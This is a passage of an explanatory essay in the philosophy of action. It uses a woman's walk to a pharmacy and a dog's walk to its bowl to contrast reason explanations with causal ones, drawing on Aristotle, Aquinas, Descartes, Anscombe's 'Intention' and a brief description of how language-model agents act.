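# Intentional description and causal explanation of behaviour: a human's walk, a dog's walk and the conduct of AI systems

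## Two ways to explain a walk

The philosophy of action studies what people and other animals do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. One of its oldest problems is that the same behaviour seems to have two different explanations. Suppose a woman walks to a pharmacy to collect medicine for her father, while at home her dog walks across the kitchen to its bowl. A physiologist could explain how the legs move in much the same way for both. Circuits in the spinal cord set the rhythm of the steps, signals from the brain start and steer them, and muscles pull on bones. The woman's walk also has an explanation in terms of what she understands (her father is ill, the pharmacy has his prescription) and what she wants. Philosophers disagree about what this second explanation adds to the first, and about how much of it applies to the dog.

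The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry begins with a rough scale. A fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle then sets apart the things that human beings do intentionally, such as going to the store, and treats them as exercises of reason. But on one reading of the *Daode Jing*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, the highest forms of human agency lie beyond reason. Philosophers usually start from human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that those who take it as their model find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. The dog's walk is an example of such simpler behaviour.

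### Many true descriptions of one walk

Any stretch of behaviour has many true descriptions. Here are six for the woman's walk.

| True description | Is she doing it intentionally? | Does it carry over to the dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles in her legs are contracting and relaxing | No | Yes |
| Her body is moving east at five kilometres an hour | No | Yes, with another speed and direction |
| She is wearing down her heels | No, though she may know it | Yes, with claws for heels |
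| She is walking | Yes | Yes |
| She is going to the pharmacy | Yes | In part |
| She is fetching her father's medicine | Yes | No |

The first two rows describe bodily movement, a change in the position of a body or its parts, and leave out what anyone is doing or why. The last three are intentional descriptions of what the woman is doing. "Going to the pharmacy" could apply to a dog only in part. The dog is going to its bowl, but if it had followed the woman, it would have been going to the pharmacy in the sense of heading there, though without understanding it as a place that dispenses medicine. "Fetching her father's medicine" also requires some grasp of what an illness and a prescription are. An assistance dog can learn to bring a particular bag on command, and its owner may well say that it is fetching the medicine, but the dog has learned to recognise the bag, not the medicine.

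Such lists could go on indefinitely. Frey (2023) gives the example of a man called Jones, who walks into a room and flips a light switch. Jones also moves certain particles about, raises his arm, lights up the room, casts a shadow on the wall, disturbs the dog and alerts a prowler outside. Frey asks which of these true descriptions are the intentional descriptions of what Jones does.

The question matters because an action can be intentional under one true description and unintentional under another. Suppose the pharmacy on Mill Street sold its last box of the medicine ten minutes ago and the woman has not heard. It is true both that she is walking to the pharmacy and that she is walking to a shop that cannot help her, but she is doing only the first intentionally. Most facts about a walk do not depend on how we describe it. If it takes twelve minutes under one description, it takes twelve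 minutes under any other. Whether it is intentional depends on how the woman conceives of what she is doing, and she can think of a place as the pharmacy without thinking of it as sold out.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson followed the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe on this point. In Davidson's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first two. Whether an action is intentional therefore depends on which description is used.

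A description of what someone is doing can fail to be intentional even when she knows it is true. The woman may know that she is wearing down her heels, but that is no part of her aim. Philosophers have disagreed about how to use the word "intention" in such cases. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined it to include every consequence people foresee of their voluntary actions, so on his definition she intends the wear on her heels. Anscombe thought this definition disastrous because it erases the difference between what people aim at and what they merely expect, as Narboux (2020) explains in *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention*.

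"Intentional" is also easy to confuse with "intentionality". To do something intentionally is to do it on purpose, but philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. The woman's belief that the pharmacy shuts at six is about the pharmacy, and her worry is about her father, though she neither believes nor worries on purpose. The dog may well have states of mind that are about its bowl, but that doesn't settle whether it walks to the bowl intentionally, as the woman walks to the pharmacy.

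### Two senses of "Why?"

A neighbour who sees the woman pass might ask why she is walking into town. She could answer him with "To fetch my father's medicine". An account of her spinal cord would not tell him what he wants to know, but it would be a good answer if a student asked a physiology lecturer in the same words.

Aristotle kept these two answers apart in the *Physics* when he listed the senses of the word "cause". One sense is the source from which a change begins, as a father is the cause of his child. Another is the end, or purpose, for which someone does something, and his example is a walk. People ask why a man is walking about, reply "To be healthy", and think they have given the cause. Modern philosophers mostly reserve the term "causal explanation" for an account of the earlier events or states, or the working parts, that brought something about. An answer that gives the agent's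 aim or grounds is a reason explanation. Philosophers still dispute whether reason explanations are a special kind of causal explanation.

Both kinds of explanation can use the word "because", and both can cite something mental. Anscombe, who identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, noticed that some answers fall in between. A man knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. Another walks up and down because a military band excites him. She called the face and the music mental causes. As Narboux stresses, the second man is walking voluntarily and even intentionally, but the music does not explain what his walking is for. So the distinction between the two senses of "Why?" is not one between mind and body. A psychologist who traced the woman's walk to a surge of anxiety would have given a mental cause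 and might still have missed her reason.

Explaining a walk by its purpose raises an old puzzle. The woman will have the medicine only after she has walked to the pharmacy, so it is hard to see how having it could explain why she set out. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, addressed this in *Man's Ultimate End*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*. He replied that the end, or purpose, comes last in the carrying out but first in the agent's intention, and that it acts as a cause through the intention. Her intention to get the medicine explains the walk, even if the pharmacy has none.

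The dog's walk has a purpose too. "To get its food" is a good answer to why the dog walked, and Aquinas would have accepted it. First Things' *Interior Senses* quotes his observation that walking animals move towards something absent that they have apprehended, so they must be able to retain what their senses have taken in. A dog that sets off for its bowl from the next room fits this well. But Aquinas thought the dog knows its purpose only imperfectly. In New Advent's text of *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, he distinguished perfect knowledge of an end, which involves knowing it as an end and seeing how the means relate to it, from imperfect knowledge, which is just apprehending the thing. The woman can consider whether to walk, to telephone for a delivery or to wait until morning. The dog, in his view, apprehends the food and moves at once, without deliberating, so its movement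 is voluntary only in an imperfect sense. This is more generous than his earlier remark in *Man's Ultimate End* that things without reason tend to their ends as though something else moved them, as an archer moves an arrow. Even there, he allowed that animals, unlike arrows, apprehend the end.

### What is left when the movement is taken away

Purposes help to explain a walk, but there is a further question about what makes it something the woman does at all. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein took the case of someone raising an arm and asked what would remain if we subtracted the arm's upward movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is commonly read as asking what distinguishes raising my arm from a similar-looking event, such as my arm going up because somebody tickles me in my sleep. The same question applies to a walk, because a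 sleepwalker's legs might take her down the same street to the same door.

Many early modern philosophers, including Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, held that a person raises an arm, rather than the arm merely going up, when a desire or an act of will causes the movement. A newer version says the cause is an intention. Critics object that both versions assume raising an arm consists of the arm's going up plus a separate ingredient, and several philosophers have argued that no analysis of this form can succeed. The common reading of Wittgenstein is contested for the same reason.

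Aquinas divided actions differently. In *Man's Ultimate End*, he used the term "human acts" only for acts that come from deliberate will, because reason and will make people masters of what they do. He called anything else a person does merely an act of a human being. His examples are a man who moves a hand or foot, or strokes his beard, while thinking hard about something else. Aquinas grants that such movements have a sort of imagined end, but not one that reason has set beforehand. If the woman shifts her bag to the other shoulder without noticing, her movement is an act of this kind.

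Aquinas lists walking as an act that the will commands and the body carries out, unlike the act of willing itself. In New Advent's text, he says that force can stop the limbs from obeying, and that a man may be dragged along, but never of his own will. Someone who blocked the pharmacy road would prevent the woman's walk but not affect her willing. Her individual steps are harder to classify because she doesn't deliberate about any of them. They are most naturally read as part of the walk she has decided on, though if deliberation is strictly required, much everyday movement is hard to classify.

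### How Descartes moved the line between mind and body

Aquinas could say that the will commands a walk without thinking of the legs as a machine waiting for instructions. Aristotle and the medieval philosophers who followed him held that a soul makes a living body one living thing and organises its activities. In *The Intellectual Animal*, Vogler (2019) attributes to Aquinas the view that a human being has a single soul that does all of this. Taking in food, moving about and sensing were therefore activities of the soul, and they were also activities of the body. In *La filosofía analítica y la espiritualidad del hombre*, a lecture published in Spanish, Anscombe insists that they were activities of bodies in so far as those bodies are alive, and could not happen without a body.

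In that lecture Anscombe traces the change to the second of René Descartes's *Meditations*. Descartes starts with the old list, on which nourishment and movement belong to the soul, and tests each item by whether he can doubt it. He can doubt that he has a body, and therefore that he walks, but not that he seems to see and hear. Anscombe argues that by the end the division is between what a person can express with a psychological verb in the first person present ("I see", "I want", "I am in pain") and everything else. Sensation now counts as immaterial, which would have astonished a medieval philosopher, and walking counts as purely material.

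Descartes described the machinery in *The Passions of the Soul* (1649; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2010). The heat of the heart drives the finest parts of the blood into the brain. These "animal spirits" are ordinary matter, only very small and very fast. They leave the brain through pores and run down the nerves to the muscles. Muscles come in opposed pairs, and the one that receives slightly more spirits from the brain shortens and pulls the limb. Sights and smells tug at fibres inside the nerves, which open some pores more than others and so direct the spirits to particular muscles. He argues that none of this requires a soul, since we find it hard not to blink when a friend thrusts a hand at our eyes in fun, even though we know that no harm will come and do not want to blink.

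He applies this explicitly to walking. When people walk without any input from the will, as they often do, the movement depends only on the layout of the body and the course of the spirits, just as a watch runs by its spring and wheels. He says the same of everything people do that beasts also do. Willing to walk, however, is an action of the soul, which moves a small gland in the brain and through it the spirits, the nerves and finally the legs. On this account, the woman on her errand and the dog on its way to the bowl move their legs by the same kind of mechanism, but her walk has an additional first cause, her act of will. If she strolls home lost in thought, that cause may be missing, and her walk is then of the same kind as the dog's.

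On this view, Wittgenstein's subtraction leaves an act of will in the woman's case and nothing in the dog's. Descartes's dog also has far fewer powers than Aquinas's. The historian of philosophy Gary Hatfield notes that Descartes reduced matter to size, shape, position and motion, thought of animals as machines, and denied them the cognitive powers that Aristotelian psychology attributed to them. Hatfield also cautions that Descartes did not mean to put the human mind outside nature. But Descartes did separate the two explanations of the woman's walk in a new way. An Aristotelian had a single activity of a living body to explain, whereas Descartes had a mechanism that can run by itself and a soul that sometimes sets it going. Anyone who rejects the soul then has to explain what role, if any, her reasons still have.

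Anscombe thinks the mistake is to look for an extra event, and illustrates it with pointing. A person can point at an object's colour or at its shape with exactly the same movement of the finger. Following Wittgenstein, she says that the difference depends on the person having the concept of colour, and on what happens before and after the gesture, such as an attempt to match two paints. No inner act of meaning the colour need occur. If walking to fetch medicine is like pointing at a colour, it is a mistake to look for an additional inner item that turns leg movements into an errand. A defender of volitions can answer that pointing is a special case, since it is a way of communicating and walking usually is not.

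### Language models and AI agents

People now give both kinds of explanation for the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, which its developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. Many models write text before their answer or next step, known as written reasoning or chain of thought. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. If the woman had left the errand to such an agent, she might say that it opened the pharmacy's website to renew the prescription. An engineer could describe the same step as a long series of multiplications and additions that ended in a command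 to load a page.

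## Anscombe on human action and its descriptions

The idea that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe, who developed it in *Intention* (1957) over fifty-two short sections. Many readers find these sections hard to follow. The sentences are clear enough, as Millgram remarks in *The Intention of Intention* (2026), but it is difficult to see how the parts of the argument fit together.

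The philosopher Rachael Wiseman places the writing of *Intention* in the years 1956 to 1958, when Anscombe was publicly opposing Oxford University's decision to honour Harry Truman, the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay, reprints part of her pamphlet against the degree. She argued that Truman had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to his ends, and that this is always murder. She did not think an army commits murder when it attacks munitions factories as carefully as it can, even if some innocent people are certain to die. The difference lies in what the people giving the orders are doing intentionally, so her argument needed a sound account of intention.

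### The question "Why?"

People speak of intention in three ways. Before she leaves home, the woman may express an intention for the future by telling her father "I am going to fetch your medicine". Once she is in the street, she is walking intentionally, and she is walking with the intention of getting the medicine. Anscombe thought it useless to look inside the woman for a special state common to all three. Her alternative was to look at what would justify a statement, which *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) illustrates with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who means it as a prediction will support it with evidence, such as having failed every other exam on the course. A student who intends to fail will instead give a reason for finding failure attractive, perhaps that it will annoy his parents.

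Anscombe holds that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She sees that this is not enough, because anyone who doesn't know which sense of "Why?" she means won't know what "reason for acting" means either. Reasons can't be distinguished from causes by saying that causes come before an action and reasons lie ahead of it, since "He killed my father" is a reason for killing someone and refers to the past. So she instead collects the answers that show "Why?" does not apply in this sense.

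One of them is "I was not aware I was doing that". In her example, a man is sawing an oak plank that belongs to Smith, and the saw is squeaking. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, although sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. If he honestly says that he had no idea whose it was, there is no point in asking him why he is sawing Smith's plank, but one can still ask why he is sawing a plank. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who, with a single blow, struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. The answer is not always believable. If the man said he didn't know he was sawing a plank at all, his listeners would struggle to work out what he meant, and might conclude that he had never learned the word "plank".

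Another answer is that the movement was involuntary. Because that word takes for granted the distinction Anscombe is trying to explain, she introduces the idea of knowledge without observation. A woman normally knows whether her knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a sensation such as a tingle. She knows some of her involuntary movements in the same way, such as the jerk her body sometimes makes as she falls asleep, but she doesn't know without observation what causes the jerk. Speaks explains that if she opens the door because she hears a knock, she needs her ears to know about the knock, but no further evidence to know that it is why she opened the door. Speaks adds that Anscombe must also exclude movements that people know about only by watching themselves. A patient in physical therapy might know only from looking in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles, and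 it would make no sense to ask for her reason.

"For no particular reason" does not have this effect. Anscombe compares it with "None" as an answer to how much money someone has in his pocket, which is a good answer. But she denies that this could be the only answer anyone ever gave. On her view, if nobody ever did one thing for the sake of another, there would be no such question and no such thing as intentional action. Speaks is not convinced. If someone once acted intentionally for no reason, and nothing else intentional ever happened, people might well lack the concept of intentional action, but it doesn't follow that the act was not intentional.

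When the question applies, the agent may answer by mentioning the future ("to get the medicine"), interpreting the action ("out of kindness"), or citing something past that the agent regards as good or bad. For example, the woman might say that her father nursed her through an illness when she was small.

Speaks collects several counterexamples to this as a definition. Someone trying to make ten carbon copies at once may be making them intentionally, although he won't know whether all ten have come through until he checks. A self-deceived person can act intentionally and be wrong about why, and psychologists have since gathered evidence that people often misreport their reasons. A dizzy person can feel that she is falling and that dizziness is making her fall, yet she is not falling on purpose. Speaks concludes that a weaker claim survives, that whenever people do something intentionally,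 there is something they are doing that they believe they are doing. The man with the carbon paper at least knows that he is pressing on the page. The weaker claim seems right, but it doesn't distinguish intentional actions from others, which is what Anscombe wanted the question to do. It is better to treat "Why?" as a test that usually works than as an analysis of intention.

### The man at the pump

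Anscombe applies the test in her best-known example. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they can no longer be cured. The house is home to a group of party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that good men will come to power if the chiefs die, and he has told the man at the pump about the poison and the calculation. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, muscles contract and relax, and certain substances form in his nerve fibres. The arm's shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks in a rhythm.

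If somebody asked the man why he was making a face appear on the rockery, he could reply that he hadn't noticed. The same goes for the muscles and the rhythm. Four other descriptions pass the test, and Anscombe arranges them in what she calls the A-D order. He is moving his arm up and down (A), working the pump (B), replenishing the water supply (C) and poisoning the inhabitants (D). Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and the last can answer the question "Why?" about any of the earlier ones. Anscombe counts this as one action with four descriptions. Since the pump feeds the house and the water is poisoned, moving his arm is, on this occasion, poisoning the people inside.

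The woman's walk has the same structure. She is walking down Mill Street, going to the pharmacy, fetching her father's medicine and looking after her father. If a neighbour asked "Why?" at any point, she would answer with the next description in the series or a later one. She is also wearing down her heels, but that description isn't part of the series because she isn't walking in order to wear them down, or wearing them down in order to achieve anything else.

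Millgram compares the descriptions to Russian dolls, with each action inside a larger one, so asking why someone is doing the smaller thing means asking what larger thing she is doing. The larger action need not come after the smaller one. In an example from Anscombe's later work, a person puts ink on paper with a few strokes of a pen, and in doing so writes something, signs her name, joins a petition, takes part in a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation, and keeps a promise to some conspirators.

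Such a series ends somewhere. The man hopes that good government will follow from the deaths, but Millgram thinks the man has too little idea of how this would happen to count as bringing in utopia by working the pump. It is less clear where to draw the line for his nearer aims. God and the Good Life counts saving hundreds of lives among the things he is doing intentionally, though he may well fail to save anyone. The woman's case is easier. She may hope that her father will live to see his great-grandchildren, but few people would say that this is what she is doing on Mill Street.

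The agent's beliefs also limit the series. Nobody can go upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement. If the woman accepted that the pharmacy had sold out, she could keep walking there, but no longer to get the medicine, and she would have to give the neighbour a different answer.

Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so if it is true, he is not poisoning the household intentionally on Anscombe's criterion, although he knows that he is doing it. But Anscombe holds that he does not settle what his intention is by announcing it, aloud or to himself. Speaks explains that someone could say "I hereby intend to be honest" in his head as a joke, so no inner sentence can amount to an intention by itself. It matters much more whether pumping is the man's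 regular job, and whether he did anything that only a poisoner would bother to do. Even if his plea is true, it concerns only what he intended, and he still knowingly supplied poisoned water to a house with families in it.

### Knowledge of what one is doing

The man at the pump can say what he is doing without looking. But poisoning a household is an event in the world, and it is puzzling how anyone could know about it except by observation. Anscombe rejects the idea that he knows his intention directly and finds out the rest by watching. If what he knows directly is a pure act of will, it is hard to say where that act takes place or what it is. He might instead know directly whatever sets his body moving, but then he ought to know most about his muscles, and people generally know very little about those. Speaks points out that someone can know that she is swimming the butterfly with hardly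 any idea of how she does it.

Her own account starts from a shopping list. A man goes round the town buying what is on his list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. But if butter is on both lists and the man has actually bought margarine, the detective can correct his mistake by changing his record, while the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing his list.

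The woman's knowledge that she is going to the pharmacy is like the shopper's list. If she turns left towards her office out of habit, the mistake is in her walking, whereas the neighbour who thinks she is going to the pharmacy has a false belief about where she is heading.

Anscombe calls the woman's knowledge "practical knowledge". According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, this is the same as knowledge without observation, seen from another angle. The term "practical knowledge" comes from medieval thinkers, above all Aquinas, while the idea of knowing without observation comes from Wittgenstein's late writings. Anscombe illustrates practical knowledge with a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what his workers are doing because he ordered it, and she thinks we all know our own intentional actions this way. Ozaltun argues that the example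 serves as her definition of practical knowledge.

Anscombe herself raises the difficulty of what the director knows if nobody carries out his orders. It doesn't seem enough to say that the mistake is in the performance. If the builders have gone home, no wall is going up, so he does not know that one is. The shopping list shows that an agent's idea of what she is doing relates to the facts differently from an observer's, but not that the agent never needs to look. The woman uses her eyes to find the street, avoid the traffic and read the sign over the shop. She doesn't learn from them that she is going to the pharmacy rather than past it. Anscombe's claim is most convincing when it is limited to this description, which shows how everything else the woman sees and does fits together.

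The same order of means and ends appears in what Aristotle called practical reasoning, though Anscombe says she recognised this only after reaching her own results. Someone could set out the woman's reasoning in steps, from her father's need for the medicine to the pharmacy that stocks it and the street that leads there. These steps describe how her aims and means are related, whether or not she thinks of any of them, and it would be absurd to suppose that she recites them as she puts on her coat. The reasoning starts from something she wants, and others can ask what is desirable about anything a person wants. Once the person answers "It will stop the pain", there is no longer any point in asking "What for?"

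### "Intentional" as a form of description

Anscombe therefore denies that an action is intentional because of an extra feature that exists while the agent performs it. Millgram reconstructs one of her arguments as follows. Suppose an intentional action were a bodily activity plus a separate ingredient. Since the activity has many descriptions, the ingredient would have to determine which of them the activity is intentional under. But if the ingredient were really separate, it could determine any description at all. Somebody chopping vegetables in the kitchen could turn out to be intentionally commuting or enlisting in the army.

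Millgram doubts that this argument will persuade anyone who holds the opposing view, and that seems right. The American philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, treats an intention as a mental state that directs what a person does. A state that directs the chopping of vegetables has to fit the vegetables and the knife, so it could hardly be an intention to enlist. Similarly, Speaks thinks the argument works only if the supposed extra feature is physical and internal to the agent.

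In sections 46 and 47, near the end of the book, Anscombe argues that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events. To describe what happened as building a house or paying a gas bill is already to treat it as something a person might have a reason for doing. She compares this with calling chalk marks on a blackboard words, which already treats them as the kind of thing that has a meaning. Nobody first identifies the marks as words and then discovers that they mean something. Similarly, human movements are not a class of physical events that happen, for some undiscovered reason, to be open to the question "Why?". On this view the woman's walk is a single event, and it is an errand because this form of description, with its series of answers to "Why?", truly applies to it, not because of some hidden part of the event.

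The chapter *G. E. M. Anscombe and the Problem of Consciousness* goes further and attributes to Anscombe the thesis that physiological explanation of action depends on intentional explanation. A graphologist can study handwriting without attending to its meaning, but there would be no graphology if writing meant nothing. Likewise, without the concept of human action, nobody would have reason to take a special interest in these particular molecules. This is plausible for a physiologist who wants to know how people carry out decisions, and the pump example mentions substances that interest physiologists because they form during voluntary movement. It is less plausible for the study of walking as such. A researcher who measures how the spinal cord times a dog's steps has a well-defined subject even if nobody asks what the dog is walking for.

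### The stalking cat

In section 47, Anscombe says that we certainly ascribe intentions to animals, even though intentional actions are those to which "Why?" applies and a dog cannot answer that question. We do so because we describe animals in just the way she has been discussing. A cat crouches and slinks along with twitching whiskers, and in doing so it is stalking a bird. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, stresses how ordinary the evidence is. If somebody asks why the cat is slinking like that, the answer is "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it."

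An animal's action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. In a later paper, "Under a Description", which Richter discusses, Anscombe imagines a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. There is only one landing, and the bird meant to land on the twig but did not mean to land in the lime. She insists that we can say this without crediting the bird with thoughts about descriptions, and that its lack of language is irrelevant. Likewise, if the dog's owner has hidden a worming tablet in its bowl, the dog is going to its food intentionally and to the tablet unintentionally.

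Anscombe holds that an animal can have an intention, but that only creatures with language or something like it can express one, because the expression of intention is purely conventional. Wittgenstein had asked what the natural expression of an intention is, and told his readers to look at a cat stalking a bird. Anscombe replied that calling this an expression of intention is no better than saying that a car, by stalling, expresses the fact that it will soon come to a halt.

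This seems an odd thing to insist on, given that she thinks anyone can see what the cat is up to. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, explains it by contrasting intention with emotion. A frightened person may scream, and can later learn to say "I'm frightened" instead. Neither the scream nor the sentence describes a feeling. "I am going to the pharmacy" does describe something, an action that has yet to take place, and no natural cry or posture could do that. Richter adds that if someone said yesterday that she was happy and today she is sad, her mood has changed and she need not have made a mistake. If she said that she was going to catch the noon train and did not catch it, then she was lying, changed her mind or failed to do what she intended. The woman going to the pharmacy can announce her errand before she starts on it, while the cat's intention shows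 only in its stalking.

So Anscombe grants the dog a short series of the same kind as the woman's. It crosses the kitchen, in doing so goes to its bowl, and does that in order to eat. But it cannot tell anyone about the series, plan it aloud for tomorrow or lie about it. She says that a cat cannot express any knowledge of its own action, which leaves it unclear whether the cat has such knowledge. Later philosophers have disagreed about whether animal and human intention are therefore different kinds of intention.

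### Pointing to a colour

Anscombe returned to the supposed extra ingredient in a 1979 lecture on Descartes and the soul, titled in English "Analytical Philosophy and the Spirituality of Man". She says most analytic philosophers see only three options: mental events take place in an immaterial substance, they are events in the brain, or talk about the mind is really talk about behaviour. She thinks Wittgenstein's remarks on pointing show a way past all three.

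Suppose that someone points at a blue vase. To point at the lamp beside it instead, she would have to hold her finger in a different direction. The same is true of pointing at a blue patch rather than a red one. But the colour and shape of the vase are in the same place, so the direction of her finger cannot determine which of them she is pointing to. People could agree to crook a finger for shapes, but a crooked finger would then indicate shape only because of that agreement. Even ordinary pointing is not purely physical. A straight stick lying on the ground points in two opposite directions or, in the sense in which people point, in none.

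The next suggestion is that a particular experience goes with pointing to a colour. Wittgenstein allowed that there are characteristic experiences of attending to a shape, though they don't occur every time. But there is no such experience of pointing to a chess piece as the king rather than as a bit of wood. Even if one did occur every time, we would still have to look at what came before and after the pointing to decide what the person was pointing to.

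Anscombe relies instead on the person's concept of colour and on the surrounding events. The only guarantee that someone has the concept is that she speaks a language in which it has a place. Given the surrounding events, there must also be something for the pointing to achieve, such as matching a paint or teaching somebody a new colour word. The same account applies to the woman. On another day she might walk to the same door at the same speed for the exercise, and feel much the same on the way. Today's walk counts as fetching medicine because she knows what medicine is, a prescription is waiting, and she will ask for it when she arrives, or look for another shop if this one is closed.

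It would be natural to conclude that thinking is just behaviour in suitable surroundings. Anscombe considers two models for this view, paying and winning. Paying always involves doing something, such as handing over coins, which counts as payment only because of a community's customs. A winning jump is simply the jump that no rival could equal, with no separate act of winning, and a competitor can even win because all the others have withdrawn. She says that Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher best known for attacking Descartes's picture of the mind, came to roughly this view in his last years.

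These models fit some cases well. When a man doing a jigsaw gives a start, turns a piece round and tries it the other way up, anybody watching can see what he has just thought. But when another man half closes his eyes or suddenly smiles, only he can tell us that he has had a thought about the binomial theorem. If thinking were like paying, he would have to have done something that counted as having that thought, and perhaps he did nothing of the kind. Winning is a better comparison because it requires no act, but whether someone has won still depends on a contest and on what the other competitors have done. The thought about the theorem may have nothing to do with the man's circumstances or with anything he is doing at the time.

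A dualist will say that an immaterial event must therefore have taken place. Anscombe disagrees, and points to people who calculate rapidly on paper. What they are doing is easy to see, and it is thinking just as much as the silent man's thought is. She thinks it is a mistake to look for an event, material or immaterial, to carry the thought.

She does, however, keep the word "spirit". Pointing to a colour is a bodily act, but none of its bodily features makes it a pointing to the colour. So she calls it an act of man *qua* spirit, meaning that a human being does it in virtue of being a spirit, not that an immaterial substance performs a second act of pointing. She denies that this is an explanatory hypothesis. If it were, she would be proposing some further thing to account for the gesture, and people could look for evidence of it, but she proposes nothing of the kind. At most, she says,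 the phrase helps in some circumstances to explain what the concept of spirit is. She recalls that the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, when told that he would find no soul at the tip of his scalpel, wondered whether he would find mathematics there.

Anscombe's argument seriously weakens the idea that a single inner event of any kind turns a movement into a pointing or a walk into an errand. It is less effective against a materialist who can reply that the history of a language, the paint shop and what happens after the gesture are all material facts too, only spread over more space and time. Her answer would have to rest on her closing claim that no material character or configuration is equivalent to truth, which she admits is more like a heading for many investigations than the conclusion of one. She also remarks that pointing can occur in purely animal life. A gun dog standing with its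 nose towards a fallen bird may well be pointing at the bird, but nothing the dog does could make this a case of pointing to the bird's colour.

### Three inquiries into one action

Anscombe's later paper "The Causation of Action" (1983) separates three ways of asking why somebody did something. *G. E. M. Anscombe and the Problem of Consciousness* explains them with her example of a man called Jones, who shuts the door when someone called N says "Shut the door, Jones!" A physiological inquiry treats Jones as a mechanism and goes, in her phrase, "in and in", following the sound from the ear into the brain and the signal from the brain to the muscles. A historical inquiry goes "back and back", to why N gave the order and why Jones was inclined to obey, and so to their earlier dealings with each other and with other people. An intentional inquiry concerns what Jones was aiming at. All three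 apply to the walk to the pharmacy.

| Inquiry | Question about the walk | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | How does her body produce these movements? | Signals from her brain start the rhythm in her spinal cord, and her muscles pull on her bones |
| Historical | What led up to it? | The doctor wrote a prescription on Monday, her father telephoned at noon, and she promised to go |
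| Intentional | What is she doing it for? | To get the medicine |

Many philosophers regard the historical answer as a rough version of the physiological one. N's order to Jones would be like one billiard ball striking another. Anscombe gives two reasons for thinking that a different kind of causation is involved. One is that the historical links do not hold with any regularity. Jones may have wanted to please N on many other occasions and still left the door open, and he could have left it open this time. This seems the weaker reason. A dropped match does not always start a fire either, yet it can cause one in the ordinary sense. Irregularity counts against David Hume's view that causes are constantly followed by their effects, but it does so in both cases.

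Her other reason is that the historical inquirer has to look away from the individual and into his world. No examination of what goes on inside a man will reveal whether he is signing a cheque, a petition or a death warrant. To argue for this, Anscombe uses the example of believing that a certain bank is open at five o'clock on Thursdays. She imagines scientists identifying the brain state of people who believe this, then producing it artificially in a man who has never had anything to do with the town, or with banks, clocks or days of the week. If the brain state were enough for the belief, it would follow that he believed the bank was open at five on Thursdays. She finds this inference absurd and concludes that the brain state is not enough, though she doesn't deny that everyone who has the belief is in some brain state or other.

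As the chapter notes, many people would now say that they don't find the inference absurd. But they need to explain what makes this man's state concern a bank, when nothing in his life has ever had to do with one. They could say that the scientists should also give him a lifetime of false memories of queues, cheques and closing times. It then becomes easier to accept that he believes something about a bank, so the argument is stronger against a single isolated state than against a whole artificial biography. The argument also doesn't rule out that an artificially produced state could set a person walking. If scientists could induce the state that sends the woman down Mill Street in someone who knew nothing of pharmacies, that person's legs might move in the same way. On Anscombe's view, the person would be walking but would not be fetching medicine.

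We must also be careful in distinguishing wanting as a past event from wanting as an aim. "She went because she wanted to ease his pain" may report a desire that came over her at noon and got her out of her chair. Anscombe accepts that desires can cause actions, as when a desire to impress somebody causes a person to make a fool of himself. But she thinks "because she wanted to" more often explains what the action was for and reports no earlier event. Davidson would challenge Anscombe to say what makes this the reason the woman acted on, if it did not cause her to act.

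Anscombe also has an imagined opponent object that we need to step back and look at the person's world only because of what we don't yet know, and that we won't need to once we have all the information about the brain. The bank example is effective against this objection because complete information about the woman's brain and muscles would still leave out the pharmacy, the doctor and the practice of prescribing. A scientist who added them would be stepping back, which the opponent said would become unnecessary.

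The opponent can retreat to a larger claim, that a finished science of the whole town, with its people and their past, would make the other two inquiries redundant. The example no longer helps here, because this science leaves nothing out. Anscombe relies instead on what counts as a next step in each inquiry. After "a signal reached her calf muscles", the next step inwards is an earlier event in her nerves, on which the woman is no authority. After "she is going to the pharmacy", the next step is what she is going there for, which she knows without observing herself. More information about nerves would add only steps of the first sort. The opponent might accept this and still hold that the physical facts about the town settle every fact about the errand, even if nobody could translate one explanation into the other. Anscombe's distinction between the inquiries is compatible with that. But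 he could no longer expect physiologists who had traced every signal in the woman's body to come across the fact that she was fetching medicine.

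## Davidson on reasons as causes

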